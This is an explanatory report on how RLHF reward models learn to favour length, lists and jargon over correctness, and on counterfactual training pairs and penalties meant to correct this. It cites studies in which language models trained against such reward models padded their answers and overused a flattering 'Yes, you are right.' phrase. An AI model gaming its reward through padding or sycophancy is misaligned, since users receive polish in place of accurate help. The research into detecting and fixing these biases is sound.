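# Counterfactual training pairs that separate formatting from correctness in reward models

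## What problem are counterfactual training pairs meant to solve?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use it in place of a human judge because people cannot read every answer a language model writes during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind assistants such as ChatGPT, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model so that later answers score higher. Any quirk in the scores is therefore likely to affect how the assistant answers.

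Researchers have repeatedly found that reward models score an answer on how it looks (its length, bullet points and bold type) as well as on whether it is right. Counterfactual training pairs are one proposed fix. Researchers construct extra pairs of answers in which attractive presentation and correctness no longer go together, label them by correctness, and add them to the reward model's training data.

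### How a reward model learns to score

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In some datasets people supply the labels; in others they come from an AI model or from upvotes on a website. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual recipe. A developer takes an existing language model, swaps the last layer for one that outputs a single number, and trains it on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Under this rule the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

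$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

over all pairs. For a single pair this loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3.

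The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so whatever the answers have in common cancels out, and the network learns only from the ways they differ. The label also doesn't record why one answer was chosen. If the chosen answer was correct, longer, and had a bulleted list, the network can reduce the loss equally well by using any of these properties to raise the score.

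### How style gets into the score

In open preference datasets, answers that are longer, use lists or contain technical jargon win somewhat more often than they lose. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often always picking the longer answer would match the label. It did so 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions with human labels, 59.6% on technical questions from StackExchange, where the labels come from upvotes, and 63.1% on RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which many strong open reward models are trained on. When exactly one of the two answers used list-style structure, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For technical jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

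These imbalances are mild, and the structured answer lost in about a third of such pairs. Still, a network that adds a small bonus for lists will lower its loss. If nothing else distinguished the answers, the best bonus would be the log-odds of a 65.5% win rate, about 0.64 points of score, and the average loss on those pairs would drop from 0.693 to 0.644. This gain is small but very easy to get, since detecting a list is much simpler than checking a calculation.

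Trained reward models rely on style much more than their training data would suggest. When Singhal and colleagues compared sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.72 for the WebGPT reward model, 0.55 for StackExchange and 0.67 for RLCD. WebGPT had the weakest length imbalance in its data but the strongest correlation, so the size of the imbalance is a poor predictor of the size of the bias. The difficulty of learning the rest of the signal is a likelier predictor, since the WebGPT reward model agreed with held-out labels only 61.5% of the time. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the score gap on each training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it stayed near zero. The pairs with large gaps were mostly ones that could be decided by length alone, and in the overwhelming majority of confident mistakes, the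 shorter answer was the preferred one.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found the same amplification with a different method. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one deliberately exaggerated feature: length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user, or vagueness. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the feature and the preference was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Structure was an exception, because human raters favoured the list about as often as the reward models did. The preference for lists is therefore partly a real human one, and a repair that removed it altogether would go too far. There is a stronger case for correcting the preferences for length, jargon and vagueness.

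In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), padding changed a reward model's score far more than a factual error did. A correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, which named quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

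Optimisation then makes the problem worse. In the WebGPT experiment of Singhal and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a study of lists, links, bold text and emojis, notes that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality, which is a plausible reason for this. It also reports that a reward model acquired a significant format bias even when biased examples made up less than 1% of its training data.

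One remedy is to discard pairs until long and short answers win equally often. Singhal and colleagues tried this, with uneven results. On RLCD, the correlation between length and score fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT, it fell to −0.13, but accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. Results were best on StackExchange, where the correlation disappeared, accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%, and a language model trained on the result wrote shorter answers that simulated judges preferred 57% of the time. Constructed pairs add evidence, whereas discarding pairs removes evidence about substance as well as style.

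### Four answers to one question

Four possible answers to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" can be arranged in a table. The working is the same across each row, so the columns differ only in presentation.

| | Plain | Formatted |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | CP: "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 42, so the answer is 102." | CF: the same working under the heading "Solution", one bullet point per step, 102 in bold |
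| **Wrong** | WP: "10 × 6 is 60 and 7 × 6 is 48, so the answer is 108." | WF: the same wrong working under the heading "Solution", one bullet point per step, 108 in bold |

Ordinary data typically compares a correct, formatted answer (CF) with a wrong, plain one (WP), and CF is chosen. One reason is probably that the two answers come from different models. Liu and colleagues observe that benchmark builders often take the better answer from a stronger language model and the worse one from a weaker model, and stronger models tend to be both more accurate and more polished. The label on such a pair is therefore consistent with CF being chosen either for its correctness or for its formatting.

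Suppose, as a simplification, that the reward model gives a response $a$ points for being correct and $b$ points for being formatted. CF then scores $a + b$ points higher than WP, and the loss depends only on that sum. The table compares three hypothetical reward models that have the same loss on ordinary pairs.

| Pair | Score gap | Substance only ($a=4, b=0$) | Style only ($a=0, b=4$) | Half and half ($a=2, b=2$) |
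|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: CF over WP | $a+b$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Flipped: CP over WF | $a-b$ | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Content: CP over WP, or CF over WF | $a$ | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Tie: CF against CP, or WF against WP | $b$ | 0 | 4 | 2 |

On the ordinary pair, all three have a loss of 0.018, and adding a million more pairs of the same kind would not change that. Real data is less extreme because the plain answer won in some pairs, but the Skywork count shows that these are the minority.

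The comparisons in the remaining rows do separate the explanations, and these are the pairs that researchers construct. In a flipped pair, CP is chosen and WF is rejected, so the losing answer has the favoured style. The loss is still 0.018 for the reward model that follows substance, but 4.018 for the one that follows style. To build a flipped pair from an ordinary one, researchers usually have a language model format the wrong answer and strip the formatting from the correct one. The word "counterfactual" refers to this step, because WF is what the wrong answer would have been if its writer had formatted it.

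A content pair holds the style fixed and changes the substance, so the bonus $b$ cancels out and training can lower the loss only by raising $a$. A tie pair has two answers that differ in style but are equally good or equally bad. Training pushes their scores together, for instance by setting the target probability at one half.

None of the three kinds of pair is sufficient alone. Tie pairs train the reward model to keep its score the same when only style changes (invariance), but a model that gave every answer the same score would satisfy them perfectly. Content pairs train it to change its score when substance changes (sensitivity), but they leave the bonus for formatting unchanged. Flipped pairs are attractive because they train both at once, but a model could also satisfy them by penalizing formatting, which is overcorrection. For example, $a=0$, $b=-4$ ranks CP above WF. This whole approach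 assumes that presentation should not affect the verdict, a causal assumption that needs its own defence.

The idea is older than reward models. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that a negative review became positive, or the reverse, without unnecessary changes. In this report's terms, these are content pairs. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original test reviews right but only 51.0% of the edited ones. It had learnt, among other things, that "horror" signals a bad review and "romantic" a good one. The editors had reversed the verdict and left such words alone, so in the combined data each word appeared under both labels and stopped being informative. Training on both versions gave 83.7% on original reviews and 87.3%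 on edited ones, while doubling the number of original reviews instead raised the edited score only to 54.3%. The method spread quickly to other language tasks, often with a machine doing the editing. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, repeat an early warning from that literature that a model trained on only a few kinds of edits may do worse on other kinds.

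### How researchers measure the bias and its repair

Most of the evidence on reward models comes from a handful of benchmarks, of which RewardBench is the oldest in common use. Its prompts cover chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning, and each comes with one chosen and one rejected answer. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. RewardBench is a reasonable check that a repair has not damaged general ability, but it is a weak test of style bias. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation and points out that in the maths questions, the preferred answer often puts its result inside a typeset box and the rejected one does not. A reward model can get some of those questions right by favouring the boxed answer.

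*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. The reward model must pick one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%, and leading models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The Ties section contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. To do well on these, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. Ties therefore comes close to testing both sensitivity to correctness and invariance to differences among correct answers.

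RM-Bench, from Liu and colleagues, is the benchmark that tests style bias most directly. For chat, maths and code, the same language model, GPT-4o, wrote both the correct and the wrong answers, which removes the clue of a stronger author. In chat the researchers induced it to insert factual errors; in maths and code they sampled repeatedly and sorted the results with known solutions and unit tests. Each answer then exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting (headings, lists, bold). Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three splits:

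- Easy: the correct answer has the richer style, as in CF against WP.
- Normal: both answers have the same style, as in CP against WP or CF against WF.
- Hard: the wrong answer has the richer style, as in CP against WF.

The differences in style are large. In the chat portion a concise correct answer averages 40 tokens and a wrong one with Markdown 489.

A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits. The gap between the Easy and Hard scores therefore indicates how much a model relies on style, while the Normal score indicates how well it distinguishes correct from incorrect responses when style doesn't help. If a fix raises the Hard score and lowers the Easy score by the same amount, the model has stopped following style, but the overall score can stay flat because it averages the three splits. The Normal score also has to rise to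 show that the model has become better at judging correctness.

The top reward model in the 2024 evaluation, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is below chance. Reward models with ordinary training still showed this pattern in 2026. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Google's Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork data, and it scored 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4%. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) report Hard scores of 44.6% to 60.0% for five existing reward models before any correction. The best of those five belongs to a series whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. This was expensive, but according to Wang and colleagues it gave state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting. Careful curation at large scale therefore also helps, so the case for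 constructed pairs depends partly on whether they cost less.

Benchmarks of this sort score the reward model alone. Researchers often test it in use with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the researchers check the picks. If the candidates were CP, WP and WF, a reward model with $b$ greater than $a$ would pick WF. Malik and colleagues ran this test with 16 candidates per prompt and 113 reward models, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the selected answers. The benchmark score predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Above a modest score, better reward models brought little further gain, and results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model came from different lineages.

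The last yardstick applies to the finished language model. AlpacaEval puts 805 instructions to it and to a baseline model, and a GPT-4 judge compares the answers; the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the model under test. The judge has a length bias of its own. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, moved one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% merely by asking it to be concise or to be detailed. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

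$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\big(\Delta\text{length}/s\big) + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's advantage over the baseline, $\Delta\text{length}$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$, while $\phi$ and $\psi$ are fitted weights. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with human rankings on Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The regression has no term for lists, headings or bold type, so a language model that had learnt to win by formatting could keep much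 of that advantage.

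## What does it mean to treat style as a nuisance variable?

A nuisance variable affects the data but should have no bearing on the conclusion. For example, a doctor comparing X-rays from two hospitals has to ignore differences caused by the machines. Treating style as a nuisance variable means assuming that headings, bold type and extra words change the text a reward model scores without changing how good the answer is. Anyone who labels two answers that differ only in formatting as a tie relies on this assumption, which is false for some prompts.

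### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Questions about how style affects a score fall into three levels of increasing strength. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) takes these levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Association concerns which things occur together in the data as found, such as whether longer answers get higher scores. We write this as $P(R \mid L)$, the distribution of the score $R$ among answers of length $L$. An association need not be causal. Countries that eat more chocolate per person have more Nobel laureates, but national wealth influences both, so giving people more chocolate would not produce more laureates.

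An intervention sets the length $L$ from outside, so its usual causes, such as the writer's skill, no longer affect it. The resulting distribution of $R$ is written $P(R \mid \text{do}(L))$.

A counterfactual concerns one particular case, such as what a 300-word answer that scored 4.7 would have scored if its author had made the same points in 100 words. With text, an editor can write the short version and score both. In medicine nobody can observe both outcomes, because a patient either took the drug or didn't. Kim and colleagues argue that such counterfactuals can be produced in practice if content and length have separate controls. In their set-up, an instruction sets the length and a reference answer fixes the content.

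*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a toy model to illustrate how association misleads. A hidden cause, user engagement, raises both the quality of an answer's content $C$ and its length $L$. Human preference is $Y = 2C$ plus noise, so length has no effect on it. The reward model is given the exact length but only a noisy measurement of the content. As a numerical illustration, suppose $C$ and $L$ each equal the hidden cause plus independent noise, the measurement of $C$ adds more noise, and each of these terms has a variance of 1. A least-squares fit then puts a weight of 1.2 on measured content and 0.4 on length, so five units of padding raise the reward by 2 points. With a perfect measurement of content, the weights would be 2 and 0, so the bonus for length comes from the difficulty of measuring content. This is consistent with the WebGPT result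 of Singhal and colleagues, where a reward model that predicted the labels poorly relied heavily on length.

### Four ways to draw the line

Four papers make the claim about style an explicit assumption. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method called CROME. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents another, also called RRM, short for "robust reward model". *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyses training on tie pairs mathematically. The fourth, by Kim and colleagues, deals with length. In the table, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer, $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given".

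| Framing | What causes what | Assumption or goal |
|---|---|---|
| CROME | The prompt determines which causal attributes $C(y)$ matter, such as factual accuracy. The prompt and those attributes determine the true reward $R^*$. Spurious attributes $SP(y)$ are correlated with both but have no arrow into $R^*$. | $R^* = f^*(x, C(y))$, so $R^* \perp SP(y) \mid x, C(y)$ |
| Kim and colleagues | The prompt gives rise to content $C$ and length $L$, which may influence each other. Together they produce the text, and the text receives the score $R$. | Goal: $\partial R/\partial L \approx 0$ while $\partial R/\partial C \neq 0$ |
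| RRM | The prompt and both answers determine a quality signal $S$. The two answers alone determine an artifact $A$. The label depends on $S$, and the question is whether an arrow also runs from $A$ to the label. | No such arrow, so $A \perp \text{label} \mid S$ |
| Moya and colleagues | Causal features $\phi_c$ determine how useful an answer is. Spurious features $\phi_s$ merely go along with the labels in the training data. | True weights $\theta^\dagger = [\theta_c^\dagger;\, 0]$ |

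These assumptions put the boundary between style and substance in different places. CROME starts from a list of what makes an answer good and treats everything else as potentially spurious. Srivastava and colleagues justify this by arguing that the link from causal attributes to reward would stay the same with different annotators or answer writers, while the correlations involving style might change. Kim and colleagues instead name one style, length, and count as content whatever a paraphrase preserves. They concede in their conclusion that this assumes a clean separation between the two.

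The two lists can conflict over the same property. One of CROME's example rewrites improves an answer's conciseness as a causal attribute, but the paper elsewhere gives length as an example of a spurious one, and making an answer more concise nearly always shortens it. Under Kim and colleagues' scheme, a version that cuts redundant sentences has the same content and should get the same score.

RRM uses a general test instead of a list. A property is an artifact if it can be computed from the two answers without the prompt. Length, bold type and stock openings such as "Sure, here is the response:" all qualify. Liu and colleagues also prove that ordinary preference data cannot always show whether an artifact has a causal effect on the label. Their proof uses the extreme case where $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, so weight can move from one to the other without changing any predicted label.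 In the 17 × 6 example, the data likewise determined the sum $a+b$ but not how it was split between correctness and formatting.

Moya and colleagues assume that human preferences stay the same if someone changes the spurious features of an answer and holds the causal ones fixed. Yet a few lines earlier they say that spurious features can come from annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers when the quality of the content is equal. Read literally, the two statements conflict. They resolve this by calling a feature spurious by design, meaning that it shouldn't determine how the trained model behaves, even if it influences annotators. The assumption is then a decision about what to build. Their hotel-choice benchmark rests on a similar decision. The researchers wrote its value function so that a hotel's true value depends on price and distance but not on building age or renovation year,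 though a real traveller might well care about the renovation.

### What invariance requires of a reward model

The formal requirement comes from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, who studied text classifiers. Let $Z$ be the nuisance variable and $X(z)$ the text that would have existed if $Z$ had taken the value $z$, with all else the same. Counterfactual invariance means that the predictor, written $f$, gives every such version of a text the same output:

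$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

The condition applies to each text separately. In the 17 × 6 example, the formatted and plain versions of the correct answer must get the same score, and so must the two versions of the wrong answer. This sets the formatting bonus $b$ to zero and does not constrain $a$, the reward for correctness.

*DynaCF* (2026) turns the condition into a measurement for reward models. It takes a preference pair and rewrites the chosen answer to neutralise its formatting, verbosity or tone, leaving the rejected answer unchanged. If $m$ is the chosen answer's lead before the rewrite and $m^{cf}$ its lead afterwards, then $|m - m^{cf}|$ measures sensitivity to style, and a negative $m^{cf}$ means the preference has flipped. When a correct, formatted answer is compared with a wrong, plain one, removing the formatting changes the lead from $a+b$ to $a$, so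 the measure equals $|b|$. For the half-and-half reward model in the earlier table, the lead would drop from 4 to 2.

The same idea also applies to the prompt. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies the demographic details a user mentions and requires the assistant's recommendations, assumptions and tone to stay the same, though the wording may differ. It argues that standard reward models do not enforce this consistency.

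Veitch and colleagues also analyze what happens when the association between $Z$ and the label changes between training and use while the causal relationships stay the same. Under conditions they specify, the invariant predictor with the lowest error in training is also the best invariant predictor in use. Reinforcement learning causes roughly this sort of change, because once every answer has headings and bullets, having them no longer distinguishes good answers from bad. An invariant predictor loses some accuracy on data that resemble the training set, where the shortcut still works, so a small fall in held-out accuracy after a repair does not prove that the repair failed.

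### Adding pairs or adding a penalty

Constructed pairs enforce invariance directly by showing the reward model both versions of an answer. A penalty aims for the same invariance without any rewriting. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) chose a penalty in *Beyond Reward Hacking* because they considered counterfactual answers very hard to make, giving the example of turning an answer of length 100 into one of length 50. That argument weakened the same year, when Kim and colleagues had a small commercial language model write about 945,000 rewrites and an automatic filter kept nearly all of them.

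The penalty rests on a consequence of invariance. If the score ignores style, then under suitable conditions the distribution of scores should be the same among short answers as among long ones. Wang and colleagues sort the answers into $M$ bins by the nuisance variable, say length, and add a term to the Bradley–Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m' \in [M]} \text{MMD}\big(P_m(r), P_{m'}(r)\big)$$

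Here $P_m(r)$ is the distribution of scores in bin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the two bins' averages for any function in a family of smooth functions. With a suitable family, it is zero only when the distributions match.

Matching distributions is a weaker condition than invariance, as Wang and colleagues and Veitch and colleagues both acknowledge. Suppose plain answers score 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, and formatting changes each 1 to a 3 and each 3 to a 1. Both bins then contain the same mixture of scores, so the penalty is zero even though formatting moves every score by 2 points, which a tie pair would reveal.

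A more practical problem arises when style is correlated with correctness. Suppose 80% of the formatted answers in a dataset are correct but only 40% of the plain ones are, and a flawless reward model gives 4 points for correctness and nothing for formatting. Its average score is 3.2 for formatted answers and 1.6 for plain ones, so it incurs the penalty for that gap. Training can close the gap by deducting 1.6 points for formatting, which is overcorrection, or by giving correctness less weight. Veitch and colleagues list as their main limitation that their procedure discards more information than it should when a common cause links the nuisance variable to the useful part of the text. In preference data, the strength of the language model that wrote each answer is probably such a cause.

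A conditional version of the penalty compares bins separately among chosen answers and among rejected ones. This solves the problem in the example, because correct answers score 4 whether or not they have formatting. But which version is right depends on how the data arose. Veitch and colleagues show that the conditional penalty suits data in which the label affected the text, as when a reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes the review. The unconditional penalty suits data in which the text affected the label and some outside factor affected both the label and the nuisance variable. In one of their tests on product reviews, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the nuisance variable than using no penalty.

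The results of Wang and colleagues are correspondingly uneven. In a test of sycophancy, they put the phrase "Yes, you are right." before the chosen answer 80% of the time and before the rejected answer otherwise. After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.7% of test prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6% and the conditional one to 19.8%, as expected in theory, because the phrase had been placed according to the label. On film reviews, where the researchers had tied positive verdicts to topics such as music or acting, the conditional penalty again removed more bias, reducing its average size from 18.2 to 6.2, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned the topic fell from 73.9% to 57.6%. The unconditional penalty left more bias, 11.7, but raised accuracy to 88.0%. Wang and colleagues do not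 explain this trade-off. Both penalties did well on restaurant reviews, so a developer would have had little basis for choosing between them in advance.

The penalty also needs a measured nuisance variable for every answer, which is easy to get for length but hard for tone. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes a third approach, splitting the network's internal representation of an answer into a causal and a non-causal part and training the non-causal part adversarially so that nothing in it helps to predict the reward. Pairs have the advantage that a person can read them and see what the reward model is learning to ignore. They also don't interfere with a real correlation between polish and accuracy, since each comparison holds one of the two fixed or sets them against each other. Their weakness is that the rewrite used to make a pair may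 change more than intended.

### When style is part of the answer

Pairs and penalties both assume that style has no bearing on quality, but it is easy to find prompts where it does. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a table showing two potential causes of global warming. A paragraph naming two correct causes does not do what the user asked. Similarly, someone following a repair manual needs numbered steps because they will lose their place in a block of prose. Kim and colleagues nevertheless include turning prose into bullet points among the edits that preserve content.

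Length is even harder to treat as a nuisance variable, because longer answers often contain more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality of an answer into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties like consistency and the absence of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which tends to grow with length. On this account, a judge who prefers the longer answer may be responding to a real difference in quality.

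An experiment in *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a preference for longer outputs is a bias. Human judges preferred the output that the researchers had built to be excellent 70.3% of the time, but that output was almost always the longer one too. When the researchers regenerated the weaker outputs to be longer than the excellent ones, judges preferred the excellent ones only 43.7% of the time. Half of that drop, 13.3 points, is the part of the original 20.3-point advantage over an even split that went with length, which leaves 7.0 points for everything else. *JudgmentBench* does not call the 13.3 points a bias, because the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis and the regeneration may have changed quality in other ways. A preference for length can also be clearly unhelpful. In the medical answers studied in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred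 answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with the qualities that matter for patient safety.

The theory of invariance includes a precise version of this objection. Veitch and colleagues divide a text into three parts: one that the nuisance variable doesn't influence, one that doesn't influence the label, and a remainder that the nuisance variable influences and that matters for the label. In their example of the remainder, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. In a repair manual, the remainder would be the separation of the steps. They prove that an invariant predictor discards this remainder, even when it would be useful in every setting. The predictor loses nothing useful only if the remainder carries no further information about the label, a case they call purely spurious association.

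One reply uses RRM's definition of an artifact as something that doesn't depend on the prompt. Under this definition, a table that the user asked for isn't an artifact and belongs to the quality signal $S$. Only the reward model's general bias toward tables, which would persist if the prompt were swapped for an unrelated one, is a nuisance. This seems right for tables and lists, and it leaves most of the programme intact.

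Separating quality from artifacts by whether a feature depends on the prompt doesn't work as a general rule, though. Clear grammar is a virtue whatever the prompt, but the definition would count it as an artifact because one can judge it from the answer alone. The definition would also count agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion as quality, because that depends entirely on the prompt, even though it is one of the biases developers most want to remove. Dependence on the prompt is a useful sign that a style may matter, but someone still has to ask whether the style helps this user with this request.

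Whoever builds the pairs must assume more for some kinds of pair than for others. Let $a^*$ be the true value of correctness on a given prompt and $b^*$ the true value of the formatting on that prompt.

- A content pair needs only $a^* > 0$, because its answers match in style.
- A flipped pair needs $a^* > b^*$. Formatting may have some value, as long as the error costs more than the formatting adds.
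- A tie pair between a formatted and a plain answer needs $b^* = 0$.

The flipped label is safe for 17 × 6, since no layout makes up for a wrong product. It is less safe when the "error" is a slightly odd garnish in a recipe and the correct version has lost its numbered steps. The tie label fails more often. If careful readers would choose the structured version 60% of the time because it is easier to use, the accurate target is 0.6, and a target of 0.5 teaches the reward model something false.

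So the builder has to check what each prompt asks for in form, and leave out or relabel the pairs where the edit would violate the request. The choice of edit also matters, because flattening a list or cutting an example may remove something the reader needed, while deleting "It is important to note that" is harmless almost anywhere. No dataset settles these questions, and Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to judge which associations are spurious for a given use. Wang and colleagues similarly say in a footnote that "true" causality in their paper means what the user believes to be true. With tens of thousands of prompts, the builder will usually hand the judgement to a language model, whose own bias toward length may then affect the labels.

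## Why does adding such pairs change what a reward model learns?

A reward model trains on constructed pairs with the same loss as on all other pairs, so their effect depends on how they shift the balance of the whole dataset. In an ICML 2026 paper, Moya and colleagues worked out that balance for a model simple enough to solve by hand. Their equation uses a few averages over the training pairs to predict how much weight the model puts on style. It can also be used to compare ties, content pairs and flipped pairs, and it explains why flipped pairs can overshoot.

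### The balance that training reaches

Suppose a reward model describes each answer by a list of numerical features $\phi$ and scores it with a weighted sum, $r = \theta^\top \phi$. For a preference pair only the difference matters, $\Delta = \phi(\text{chosen}) - \phi(\text{rejected})$, and the Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(\theta^\top\Delta)$. Each pair pushes the weights in the direction of $\Delta$. The strength of the push is $1-\sigma(z)$, where $z=\theta^\top\Delta$ is the chosen answer's current lead. At the start, when all scores are equal, every pair pushes with strength one half. The push weakens as the lead grows, and for small leads it follows nearly a straight line:

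$$1-\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 - \tfrac{z}{4}$$

Averaged over all pairs, the push is then

$$\tfrac12\,\mu - \tfrac14\,\Sigma\,\theta, \qquad \mu = \mathbb{E}[\Delta], \quad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top].$$

The vector $\mu$ holds the average difference between chosen and rejected answers on each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the average squares of these differences on its diagonal and the average products of the differences for each pair of features off the diagonal. An off-diagonal entry is positive when the two features tend to favour the same answer. Training converges where the average update is zero, at $\Sigma\theta = 2\mu$.

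Moya and colleagues derived this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO takes as an answer's score $\beta$ times the log of how much more probable the answer has become than it was under a fixed reference model. The constant $\beta$ controls how closely the language model stays to that reference. If the model is log-linear, meaning that an answer's probability is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top\phi)$, the normalising constant is the same for both answers to a prompt and cancels. What remains is a lead of $\beta\,\tilde\theta^\top\Delta$, where $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the weights from the reference, and the balance becomes

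$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

With $\beta = 1$ and reference weights of zero, this is exactly the linear Bradley–Terry reward model, so results for log-linear DPO carry over.

### Two routes to a style weight

With one content feature $c$, such as correctness, and one style feature $s$, such as formatting, and with $\beta=1$, the balance is a pair of equations:

$$\Sigma_{cc}\theta_c + \Sigma_{cs}\theta_s = 2\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_{cs}\theta_c + \Sigma_{ss}\theta_s = 2\mu_s$$

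Solving them for the style weight gives

$$\theta_s = \frac{2\left(\mu_s - \dfrac{\Sigma_{cs}}{\Sigma_{cc}}\,\mu_c\right)}{\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{cs}^2/\Sigma_{cc}}.$$

For example, let $\Sigma_{cc}=\Sigma_{ss}=1$, $\Sigma_{cs}=0.3$, $\mu_c=0.4$ and $\mu_s=0.3$. Chosen answers are then ahead by 0.4 on content and 0.3 on style, and the answer with better content tends to have more formatting. The solution is a content weight of 0.68 and a style weight of 0.40, so the reward model gives a unit of formatting more than half the credit it gives a unit of correctness.

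Moya and colleagues split the style weight into two contributions. The first comes from the mean difference $\mu_s$. Chosen answers are more formatted on average, so formatting predicts the label, which contributes +0.66 in the example. The second, which they call leakage, comes from the correlation $\Sigma_{cs}$ between style and content and contributes −0.26. If $\mu_s$ were zero and everything else stayed the same, formatted answers would tend to have better content but win no more often than plain ones. The best fit would therefore give formatting a negative weight, −0.26.

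They conclude that the style weight is "generically" nonzero if either $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{cs}$ is nonzero. In that case, it is zero only when the two contributions cancel exactly. This exception is more important than "generically" suggests. Suppose annotators judge by content alone, following the Bradley–Terry rule with a content weight of 0.8. Answers with better content tend to have more formatting, so chosen answers are still more formatted, by 0.12 on average. The formula then subtracts $0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$, so the style weight is zero. With enough data, ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't use the straight-line approximation, also finds a zero style weight when labels depend only on content and the model measures content perfectly.

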